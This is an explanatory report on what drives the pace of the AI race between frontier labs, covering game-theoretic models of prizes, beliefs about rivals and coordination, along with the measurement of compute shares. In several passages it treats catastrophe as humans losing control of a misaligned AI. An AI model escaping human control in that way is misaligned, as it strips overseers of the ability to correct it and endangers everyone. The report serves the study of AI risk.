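# What sets the intensity of the AI race: the prize for arriving first, beliefs about rivals' timelines, and the means of coordination

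## What an AI race is and how its intensity can be measured

In an AI race, AI developers speed up because each hopes to reach some level of capability before the others. The competitors are mostly companies. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and as of December 2026 the leading ones are American. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI at the top of the industry. Meta competes too, and Chinese developers follow with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those models were closing the gap in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Governments matter here when their actions, or fear of a foreign rival, change what the companies do.

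Some writers dispute that AI competition is a race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reserve the word for a contest with a definite goal state, which excludes competition over GDP, for example. For AI, they take the goal to be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A country or company might get this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that nobody was yet racing to AGI in this sense, because governments were investing little, staff still moved between the leading labs, and many frontier models were open-weight. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so fast that pulling ahead often speeds up competitors too.

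Companies can be in a race even if no one can say where it ends, because a lab can work faster in response to its rivals. Racing intensity is how much faster a developer chooses to go than it would if all developers decided together. Suppose two labs would jointly agree to build one major new model a year each, but each builds two. Each lab's second model is the result of racing. If chips became so cheap that the labs would have agreed on two models anyway, the same output would involve no racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) formalizes this comparison. Each lab chooses the share of its computing power that goes to capability research, and the benchmark is a common rule that sets a single share for every lab. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs make as much progress in 18 months as they would in 69 months under a common rule.

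Explanations of racing intensity rely on three factors. The first is the prize, which is whatever the winner gains and the others do not, such as market leadership or strategic power. The second is what each developer believes about its rivals' progress, including how far it trusts the dates they announce. The third is coordination, which depends on whether any agreement, law or inspection system lets competitors slow down together. These factors are hard to separate in practice. For example, a RAND report models the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived risks and the perceived benefits of a first-mover advantage, which combine the prize with beliefs about it.

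### Speed and safety effort

Discussions of racing often conflate going faster with spending less on safety at a given speed. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers" because they create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. That claim is about safety effort, but a lab can also speed up without changing its safety budget.

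A lab's speed and its safety research can change independently. Gan divides a lab's computing power, or compute, among serving customers, capability research and safety research. For example, a lab might split its compute 45, 50 and 5 percent among these uses. If it moves ten points from customers to capability research, it goes faster and its safety share stays at 5 percent. If it instead moves three points from safety to customers, it goes no faster, but it learns less about how to keep its models safe.

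The first move is still dangerous, because safety knowledge takes time to build up. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. A lab that makes two years of capability progress in one reaches the same models with one year less of safety research, even if it never cuts its safety share.

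Models of the race differ in how they treat speed and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between the two. Each firm shifts its resources toward speed as more firms enter, according to the UChicago News summary, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety advances at a fixed rate outside the firms' control, and each firm chooses only its speed, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Competition raises risk in both models, but a rule that protected safety budgets would address the problem only in the first.

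### What outsiders can see

Some of this is visible from outside, and a good deal is not.

| Measure | Bears on | Visible from outside | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute spent on capability research | Speed | Figures that labs choose to publish | The logs behind them |
| Time between releases | Speed | Release dates | Stronger models in internal use |
| Capability scores over time | Speed | Benchmark results for public models | How much of a gain comes from extra effort |
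| Length of safety testing | Safety effort | The release date and any published test results | When testing began, and what the lab cut short |
| Share of research compute spent on safety | Safety effort | Occasional snapshots | The trend, and what the lab counts as safety |
| Total spending | Scale | Capital budgets | The split between customers and research |

The compute share comes closest to the definition of racing intensity, since a lab chooses it directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a mock example of a regular disclosure: 64 percent for capability research, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for classifiers that watch for misuse, 4 percent for research that does little for capabilities, and 7 percent idle. Real figures are scarcer. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in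 the week of July 13–20, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure can't be compared directly with the mock disclosure's 4 percent for research that does little for capabilities, which is a share of all compute. As a share of research compute, that 4 percent is also about 6 percent.

Measuring intensity also depends on what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies can't escape by relabeling their projects. The simplest such definition would count everything a lab does as capability work, but that would leave a restricted lab no room for safety research. They settle on a narrower definition that errs toward counting too much. Even with a good definition, outsiders would have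 to trust what companies disclose, so Larsen and Dean want an independent auditor to check the disclosures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that with verification, a company could credibly show what share of its compute goes to AI research.

Release dates can mislead in either direction about how fast a lab is progressing. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed its Mythos model without releasing it. The title of one analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, gives its estimate of the jump in capability. Anthropic's August risk report described another unreleased system, "Model 2". According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. A long gap between releases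 may therefore mean that a lab has slowed down or that it is withholding its best model.

Capability scores have a different weakness, which is that a discovery can speed up everyone's progress without anyone racing harder. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as it had before, but the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pretraining loss, which Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish, tracks how well a raw model compresses text and has a similar weakness. Labs rarely share such data, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The measure is useful, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve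 science problems.

Even when outside evaluators have access to a lab, the public may not see most of their evidence. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could accelerate other developers, so the speed of competition is hard to measure partly because of competition itself. To narrow the gap between what labs and the public know, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September. It covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic called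 compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

Racing intensity is the difference between the speed labs choose and the speed they would choose jointly. Nobody observes the joint choice, and even perfect disclosure would not reveal it. Gan's figure of 69 months comes from a model whose inputs Gan presents as a scenario, not as estimates for any actual lab. The available measures can support the claim that labs are moving faster than last year, but estimating how much of that is due to racing requires a theory of why labs move as fast as they do.

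### A game with two labs

The simplest model of an AI race has two labs, A and B, which each decide once, at the same time, whether to slow down or race. Each lab's payoff is a number representing everything it cares about, including its profits and its share of any disaster.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

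If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B reasons in the same way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both slowed.

The outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Such a combination is stable but need not be good for anyone. When both labs race, a lab that switches to slowing drops from 1 to 0, so neither switches. When both slow, either can rise from 3 to 4 by racing, so joint restraint is unstable even though both labs prefer it to both racing.

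If customers move easily to whichever model is newest, the prize for arriving first shrinks. Suppose the payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 2. A lab that races while its rival slows then gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by slowing too, so joint restraint becomes an equilibrium. Joint racing remains one, because a lab that slows alone still gets 0. This is an assurance game, in which each lab prefers to slow if the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff in a similar table only from 4 to 3, because arriving first may not bring domination, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But at exactly 3, a lab loses nothing by racing against a rival that slows, and it still does better by racing against a rival that races. Joint restraint is stable only if the payoff from racing alone is strictly lower than the payoff from slowing together.

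In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Two labs that would both rather slow down can therefore end up racing because each thinks the other probably will. A larger prize for racing alone raises the threshold. If that prize is 2.5 instead of 2, A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will slow. In the original prisoner's dilemma, A's beliefs don't affect its best choice, because racing yields exactly 1 more than slowing at every value of *p*.

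Whether a promise is enough to prevent a race depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone fails because a lab that trusts its rival's promise still gains 1 by breaking its own. If an inspector fines each lab that races, and the fine is above 1, racing alone yields less than 3, racing together yields less than 0, and slowing is best whatever the other lab does. In the assurance game, a promise is enough without a fine if it makes each lab more than 50% confident that the other will slow.

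It therefore matters which game the labs are in. Axios and the Council on Foreign Relations both describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and more than 1,200 lab employees cited "intense competitive pressure" in a statement asking Washington to help build the tools to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, which depend partly on how dangerous racing is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms adjust their speed continuously. When the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium is racing. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, which means holding capability back so that safety can keep up. At intermediate risk, both are possible, much as in the assurance game.

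If the risk is low enough, an AI race may pose no dilemma. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each if both choose unsafe development and 1 each if both choose safe development, so both are better off being unsafe. But the risk accumulates over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risk does not ruin them. Once that risk passes about 13 percent, both would have done better to be safe. People who agree about how the labs compete may therefore still disagree about whether the labs face a dilemma, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

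The two-lab game also leaves out unequal starting positions. A developer that overestimates its rival may overinvest in capability, but one that learns it is far behind may give up, as *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes, drawing on earlier models.

Those who stress the prize think labs race because arriving first is worth so much, and will slow down only when it is worth less. Those who stress beliefs think a lab moves as fast as it thinks its rivals are moving, whether or not it is right. Many people inside the labs say they would gladly slow down if they had a way to do it together. People also disagree about whether to race at all. Critics think racing destroys the advantage it is meant to secure, while advocates think someone will win and would rather it be their own side.

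## The view that the prize for arriving first sets the pace

Around 1980, economists began modeling firms that race to develop a new technology and win a prize. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) draws on this work to study AI. In the AI models, the research itself may cause a disaster that ruins the winner along with everyone else, so it is less obvious why anyone would hurry. Gan gives the most detailed answer and tries to work out how much of the hurry comes from the prize.

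### What a lab gains by arriving first

Gan models several labs through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's research share stays fixed throughout. A higher share helps the lab reach the end of the period sooner, but in the calibration it also raises the risk of catastrophe, which Gan defines as losing control of a misaligned AI.

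Gan adds up the danger of every month in the period to get a cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of getting through safely is exp(−*H*), so a cumulative hazard of 0.12 means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe, and 1.39 means 75 percent. A lab's payoff is then:

exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rT*) × (*B* + *w* × prize)

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, since a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all of them. The second discounts the payoff at a rate *r* per month until the lab's arrival date, *T*. In the brackets, *B* is what every surviving lab keeps. The prize goes only to the winner, so the lab multiplies it by its chance of winning, *w*.

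To get a lab's chance of winning, Gan computes exp(−*kT*), where *T* is the lab's arrival time in months, and divides it by the sum of the same quantity for all labs. The number *k* measures how sensitive the contest is to timing. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by exp(*k*), but if every lab arrived a month earlier, nobody's odds would change. When *k* is zero, all labs have the same chance of winning, whenever they arrive. As *k* grows very large, the contest approaches a winner-take-all race, in which the first lab to arrive is nearly certain to win even if its lead is small.

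Gan's baseline value of *k* is 0.075. At that value, a lab that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with one-third if all three arrive together. The labs in Gan's model race hard even though the prize is far from winner-take-all.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Let *V* be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if every lab takes one month longer. Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime, but it also means living with dangerous models for longer. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, *V* would be negative in Gan's calibration, and even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down.

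Now suppose *N* labs are level and one of them considers a month's delay on its own. Gan gives each lab an equal part of the total hazard, so this delay reduces hazard by only *V*/*N*. Against that, the lab loses *r*, because its payoff comes a month later. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. Each level lab has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers this by *k* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). To compare this loss with the other terms, multiply it by the prize and divide by the lab's whole stake, which is *B* + prize/*N*. If *p* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, or prize/(prize + *NB*), the result simplifies to *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*. The lab accepts the delay only if:

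*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

The threshold for a common rule is much lower. When all the labs slow down together, hazard falls by the whole of *V* and no lab's odds of winning change, so the only loss is from discounting. The industry as a whole accepts a month's delay if *V* ≥ *r*.

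Gan's baseline has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a *k* of 0.075 and a prize worth half of the industry's value, so *p* is 0.5. *Nr* is 0.75 percent and the contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent, which makes the hurdle about 8.3 percent a month. A racing lab will therefore turn down a month's delay that would, by itself, raise everyone's chance of survival by 2.5 percent. Without the contest the hurdle would be 0.75 percent, and under a common rule it is 0.25 percent. The difference between those two figures is the hazard externality, the danger that a lab's speed creates for others and that the lab ignores in its calculation.

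As in the prisoner's dilemma, the labs gain nothing when they all speed up. Because they are identical, they speed up by the same amount and arrive on the same day, so each still has the one-in-three chance of winning that it would have had at any other common speed.

The next table shows what each hurdle implies for three labs that keep 5 percent of their compute for safety research.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Research share, % of compute | Takeoff period, months | Chance of catastrophe, % |
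|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Racing, no contest (*k* = 0) | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Racing, contest half as decisive | 4.5 | 8 | 29 | 49 |
| Racing, baseline | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Racing, contest twice as decisive | 15.8 | 95 | 15 | 81 |

Halving the contest's sensitivity nearly halves the hurdle and lengthens the takeoff period by 11 months. Doubling the sensitivity raises the labs' research share to 95 percent, the maximum with 5 percent reserved for safety, but shortens the takeoff period by only about three months.

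A research share of 0.06 percent would be a near-total halt only at first, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After 69 months a lab has nearly 3,000 times as much compute as it started with, and 0.06 percent of that is more than its entire original stock. Modest cuts achieve little for the same reason. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by only about four months. Governments might not tolerate a delay of more than four years, so Gan also computes the best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months. That rule allows a research share of 7.7 percent and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

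### How much of this the prize explains

Gan inferred *k* rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research and solving for the *k* that would make them choose to. At that share a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent, while discounting and the hazard externality can explain a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, so the rest has to come from the contest. The contest accounts for 94 percent of the difference between the racing hurdle and the common-rule hurdle, but as Gan acknowledges, the assumed racing speed largely determines that figure. The contest term is a residual, so if labs hurry for reasons that the model leaves out, such as the revenue they expect from their next product, the fitting procedure attributes this to the prize as well.

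The fit also cannot distinguish a large prize from a decisive contest, because it depends only on the product of *k* and *p*. A prize worth a quarter of the industry's value, in a contest twice as decisive, would fit equally well. If *k* stays at 0.075 and *p* falls to 0.25, the labs cut research to about 8 percent, much as they do when the contest is half as decisive. Shrinking the prize therefore has a similar effect in the model to making a head start matter less.

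The scenario in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supplied the other main inputs, including the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and the three companies. AI Futures Project says it is "highly uncertain" about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offered these numbers "for the sake of example."

The result is most sensitive to the level of danger. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, because a month of delay removes less danger. The gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no prize is needed to explain the assumed speed. At 10 percent, for instance, a month of delay at 50 percent research is worth 0.63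 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that labs require even when speed earns no prize. They would exceed the 50 percent share just because they discount the future and ignore the danger to others.

This matters because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk. Gan replies, fairly, that a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future forecasters have in mind. But the argument that the prize explains the race still depends on AI being quite dangerous.

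How much credit the prize gets also depends on the order in which Gan removes the two forces that separate racing from a common rule:

- Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. This is 91 percent of the way to the common rule's 6 percent.
- Removing the hazard externality first, by having each lab count all the hazard that its own research adds, cuts it from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

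Both calculations are correct. The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of its hazard is three times as responsive to any private gain from speed, including the gain in its odds of winning. The share of the gap attributed to each force therefore depends on which is counted first. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

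The model also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months at full speed, because no value of *k* then makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. Labs still race in these cases. With *k* at its original value and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, they go to the 95 percent limit. A more serious weakness is that each lab chooses a single research share for the whole period and can't react to a rival that pulls ahead, whereas real labs do so all the time.

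Gan's model is good evidence that a moderately decisive contest for a large prize could produce very fast racing, but weak evidence that one has done so, because Gan chose the speed first and then found a contest that would produce it. The claim that "the prize explains nine-tenths of the race" fails when the order of the calculation changes, though in most of Gan's variations the prize still explains more than half of the gap.

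### More labs, and labs that publish everything

In Gan's model, each extra lab makes the others race harder because it is one more rival to take the prize from, and because each lab then counts a smaller fraction of the total hazard as its own. If the prize stays at three times *B*, the hurdle rises from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four, and the research share rises from 11 to 50 to 95 percent.

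Part of this comes from how Gan divides up the danger. The total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so adding a fourth lab makes each of the other three less dangerous. This assumption isolates the strategic effect but is hard to believe literally, so Gan also tries a version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard of its own. The contest's part of the hurdle then peaks at three labs, and beyond that each lab may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

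More surprisingly, labs in Gan's model slow to the coordinated pace without any agreement to slow down if they all publish their capability findings immediately. They then work from one shared frontier, so no lab can get ahead, and moving faster doesn't improve its odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research also advances every other lab's models, so its effects on the shared hazard and on arrival dates grow in the same proportion. Each lab then weighs the danger against the benefit just as a common rule does, and the hurdle falls to *r*.

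Real openness falls well short of this. A lab can publish after six months and keep a six-month head start, or publish some findings and race on the rest. Even releasing a model's weights does not reveal everything its developer learned in making it. Gan also leaves out foreign labs, which would get the findings too. The result is less useful as a policy than for showing that labs race because they can keep a lead to themselves.

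### Racing for something of negative value

Gan holds safety effort fixed and leaves the effects of higher safety spending to a separate calculation. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, firms instead trade safety against speed. More safety lowers the chance that AGI brings "doom" but slows the firm down, which reduces its chance of reaching AGI first.

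In this model, dividing the same resources among more firms makes the industry both faster and more dangerous. Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources. If a single firm owns them all, it has no rivals, so extra speed only brings AGI sooner. If ten firms have 10 units each, speed also helps each firm beat the other nine to the prize, so each moves some of its resources from safety to speed. If one firm moves less than the others, the main effect is that it loses the race.

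Beyond a critical number of firms, firms in the model race for AGI even though getting it has a negative expected value for them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, doom is worth −200 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 40 percent. Building AGI is then worth 60 − 80, or −20. But if a rival builds it, the firm gets no prize and faces the same chance of doom, which is worth −80. The firm therefore races, although everyone would get zero if nobody built AGI. With fewer firms, each might spend enough on safety to lower the chance of doom to 20 percent, and building AGI would then be worth 80 − 40, or +40. The critical number of firms is the point where this value changes sign.

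According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had competed, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would explain why executives warn that AI could kill everyone while investing billions in building it, and why they might sincerely want regulation that binds them and their rivals.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In an industry below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because firms can do more safety work alongside their capability work, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project that encourages private firms to take more care.

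*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of when to invest and deploy. If the winner takes all, waiting has little value, and there is a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. A larger potential catastrophe widens this region, because being second is worth nothing anyway. Fudenberg and Koh found nearly the opposite, that firms pace themselves when the risk is high. One reason for the difference is that a firm in their model can respond when its rival slows down, whereas firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues choose only once. Whether fear of disaster restrains a race therefore depends partly on whether competitors can react to each other before it ends.

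### Whether another competitor makes things worse

Gan finds that more competitors make the race more dangerous, and so do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but their models add competitors in different ways. In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own computing power, as a well-funded startup would. In the other model, the industry's existing resources are split among more firms, as would happen if a court broke up a large company.

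Polborn had earlier reached a different conclusion in a solo paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but if any player goes past an unknown threshold, everyone is ruined. Two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes them more careful.

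In Polborn's model, adding rivals can lower the risk of catastrophe because that risk depends only on the most reckless player. Any player who loosens restrictions beyond the common level faces the full added chance of ruin, however many rivals there are, but a little extra recklessness is less likely to win the contest when there are more of them. If the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and the contest is moderately decisive, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe with two players and 2.6 percent with ten in the safest equilibrium. Everyone being as reckless as possible is also always an equilibrium, since one player's restraint can't lower the risk if nobody else shows any.

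The disagreement is mostly about whether danger comes only from the most advanced system in the world or from every lab that might lose control of its own models. In the first case, Polborn's reasoning applies and more rivals could help. In the second, more labs means more chances of disaster, even if each becomes somewhat more careful. The second case seems closer to the present industry, where several labs run powerful unreleased systems internally. That favors the view that extra competitors add risk, though less than Gan's baseline implies.

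In Polborn's example, the decisiveness of the contest matters more than the number of players. When the contest is ten times as decisive, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent with two players and 21 percent with ten. If the contest is decisive enough, maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium even when the prize is trivial next to the possible loss, because a tiny advantage is enough to win the whole prize.

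### The prize that labs believe in

The prize does not have to be real in these models. In Gan's formula, *k* and *p* affect the race only through each lab's calculation. If head starts were worthless but every lab believed that *k* was 0.075, they would still put half of their compute into research, finish in 18 months and run the same 75 percent risk. They would learn only afterward that the head start was worthless. UChicago Harris describes the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as starting from what firms "believe" about the value of being first, much as RAND's model starts from what states believe. The actual value of arriving first bears on a separate question, which is whether labs are making a mistake.

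In Polborn's model, all players end up equally reckless, and the player who values winning most determines how reckless they can be. A single lab that overestimates the prize may therefore be enough to speed up rivals who would have been content with a slower race.

The prize may also include things other than money. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Cowen (2026) argues that it is too cynical to think Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI are racing just for money, since they already have plenty. Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, Cowen says each believes that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, and that his own company would serve the world best by winning.

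Gan's prize is purely commercial, but the formula can include this motive. Suppose each lab's leaders think that losing to a rival would wipe out half of the value *B* that they would otherwise keep. Winning then brings the prize and also prevents that loss, so *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The hurdle rises from 8.3 to about 11.3 percent a month, which pushes all three labs to the 95 percent limit. The commercial prize is unchanged in this example, and the labs go faster only because they distrust each other. Evidence that customers switch easily between models would therefore do little to slow them.

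## The view that beliefs about rivals' progress set the pace

The labs in Gan's model know how fast their rivals are going, but real labs have to guess. Those who stress beliefs think this guess largely determines how hard a lab races. For example, American scientists on the Manhattan Project hurried to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so correcting the mistaken belief that started a race may not end it.

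### Hidden and visible rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how information affects an AI race. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

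A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The range of capabilities matters because a team can gain at most one point by skimping on safety. Skimping rarely changes who wins if capabilities run from 0 to 10, but almost any team can win by skimping if they run from 0 to 0.1.

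Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. The chance of disaster depends on what they know.

| What each team knows | The winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 1 | 0 |
| Its own capability only | Half its capability | 1/3 |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 5/12 |

A team that knows nothing estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent. If it cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.99, it raises that chance by half a percentage point, but it also adds a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay at full safety. If capabilities ran only from 0 to 1, however, the same cut would raise the chance of winning by a full percentage point, and the chance of disaster in equilibrium would be 50 percent.

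A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. At a capability of 1.5 it chooses a safety level of 0.75, and at 0.4 it chooses 0.2. But a team at 0.4 wins only if its rival is even weaker, so the teams that take the most risk seldom win.

Now suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader keeps its safety level at 0.75, it scores 0.75, and the laggard can beat that with a safety level just under 0.45. At an enmity of 1, the laggard has nothing to lose by trying. The leader can rule this out only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead. It then scores 1.2, which the laggard can't beat even with no precautions. Learning that its rival is close behind has led the leader to raise the chance of disaster from 25 percent to 70 percent. If the rival's capability had been 0.4, the leader could have chosen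 full safety and still won.

Seeing rivals' progress therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. In this example it does more harm than good, because the teams are close enough in three out of four races that the leader has to give up some safety.

Public information can be safer than private information when the teams are less hostile. At an enmity of 0.5, a trailing team still gets half the value of a rival's success, so it is less willing to take risks, and the leader can maintain a safety level of twice its lead. If capabilities run from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information. Private information becomes safer again once the range exceeds about 1.67. If capabilities run from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is 19 percent with private information and 23 percent with public information.

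The range of capability matters because a race with private information is dangerous when both teams are weak, while a race with public information is dangerous when the teams are close in capability. Doubling a wide range cuts the chance that both teams are weak to a quarter, but only halves the chance that they are close. Private information therefore becomes safer than public information as capability comes to matter more than skimping on safety. At an enmity of 1, public information is never safer than private information.

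In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using a formula for the chance of winning with the same shape as Gan's. At an enmity of 0.9 and a range of 1.44, public information is riskier only if the race is decisive enough that a lead of 0.1 gives a team more than about a 65 percent chance of winning. When luck matters more, a team that is slightly behind gains little by cutting corners, and the leader has less reason to match it. Whether labs would be safer if they could see each other's progress therefore depends on how decisive a lead is, which Gan had to infer, and on what labs believe about it. A lab that thinks a small lead is worth little may still cut corners if it thinks its rival disagrees, a possibility that Emery-Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

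In both models, a team can get ahead only by skimping on safety, so they are more about safety effort than speed. But hidden rivals can make people hurry in other ways. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022), two firms each decide how long to study a risky project before committing to it. Neither can see whether the other has already moved, so both study it less. Something similar seems to happen in structural biology, where teams race to work out the structures of molecules, usually without seeing each other's progress. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the economists Hill and Stein found that researchers in more competitive races rushed more and produced worse results. Yet the teams that came second were only about 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal, so these races are far from winner-take-all.

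### How close the finish seems

Labs also have to guess how far away the finish is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of *W* steps in which each developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Every step brings some income, for example from an intermediate product, and the first to finish also gets a large prize. A developer that ignores precautions avoids their cost and works faster, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

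In one of their examples, the prize is 10,000, each step brings in 4 for the developers to share, and precautions cost 1 per step. Ignoring precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. To see what distance does, suppose that an unsafe developer has a 60 percent chance of disaster, and a 10 percent chance at each step that someone exposes it and it loses that step's income. Their formulas then give these average payoffs per step:

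| | Finish 100 steps away | Finish a million steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 each | 1.01 each |
| Both unsafe | 30.8 each | 0.80 each |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 60.9 | 0.87 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0.84 | 0.84 |

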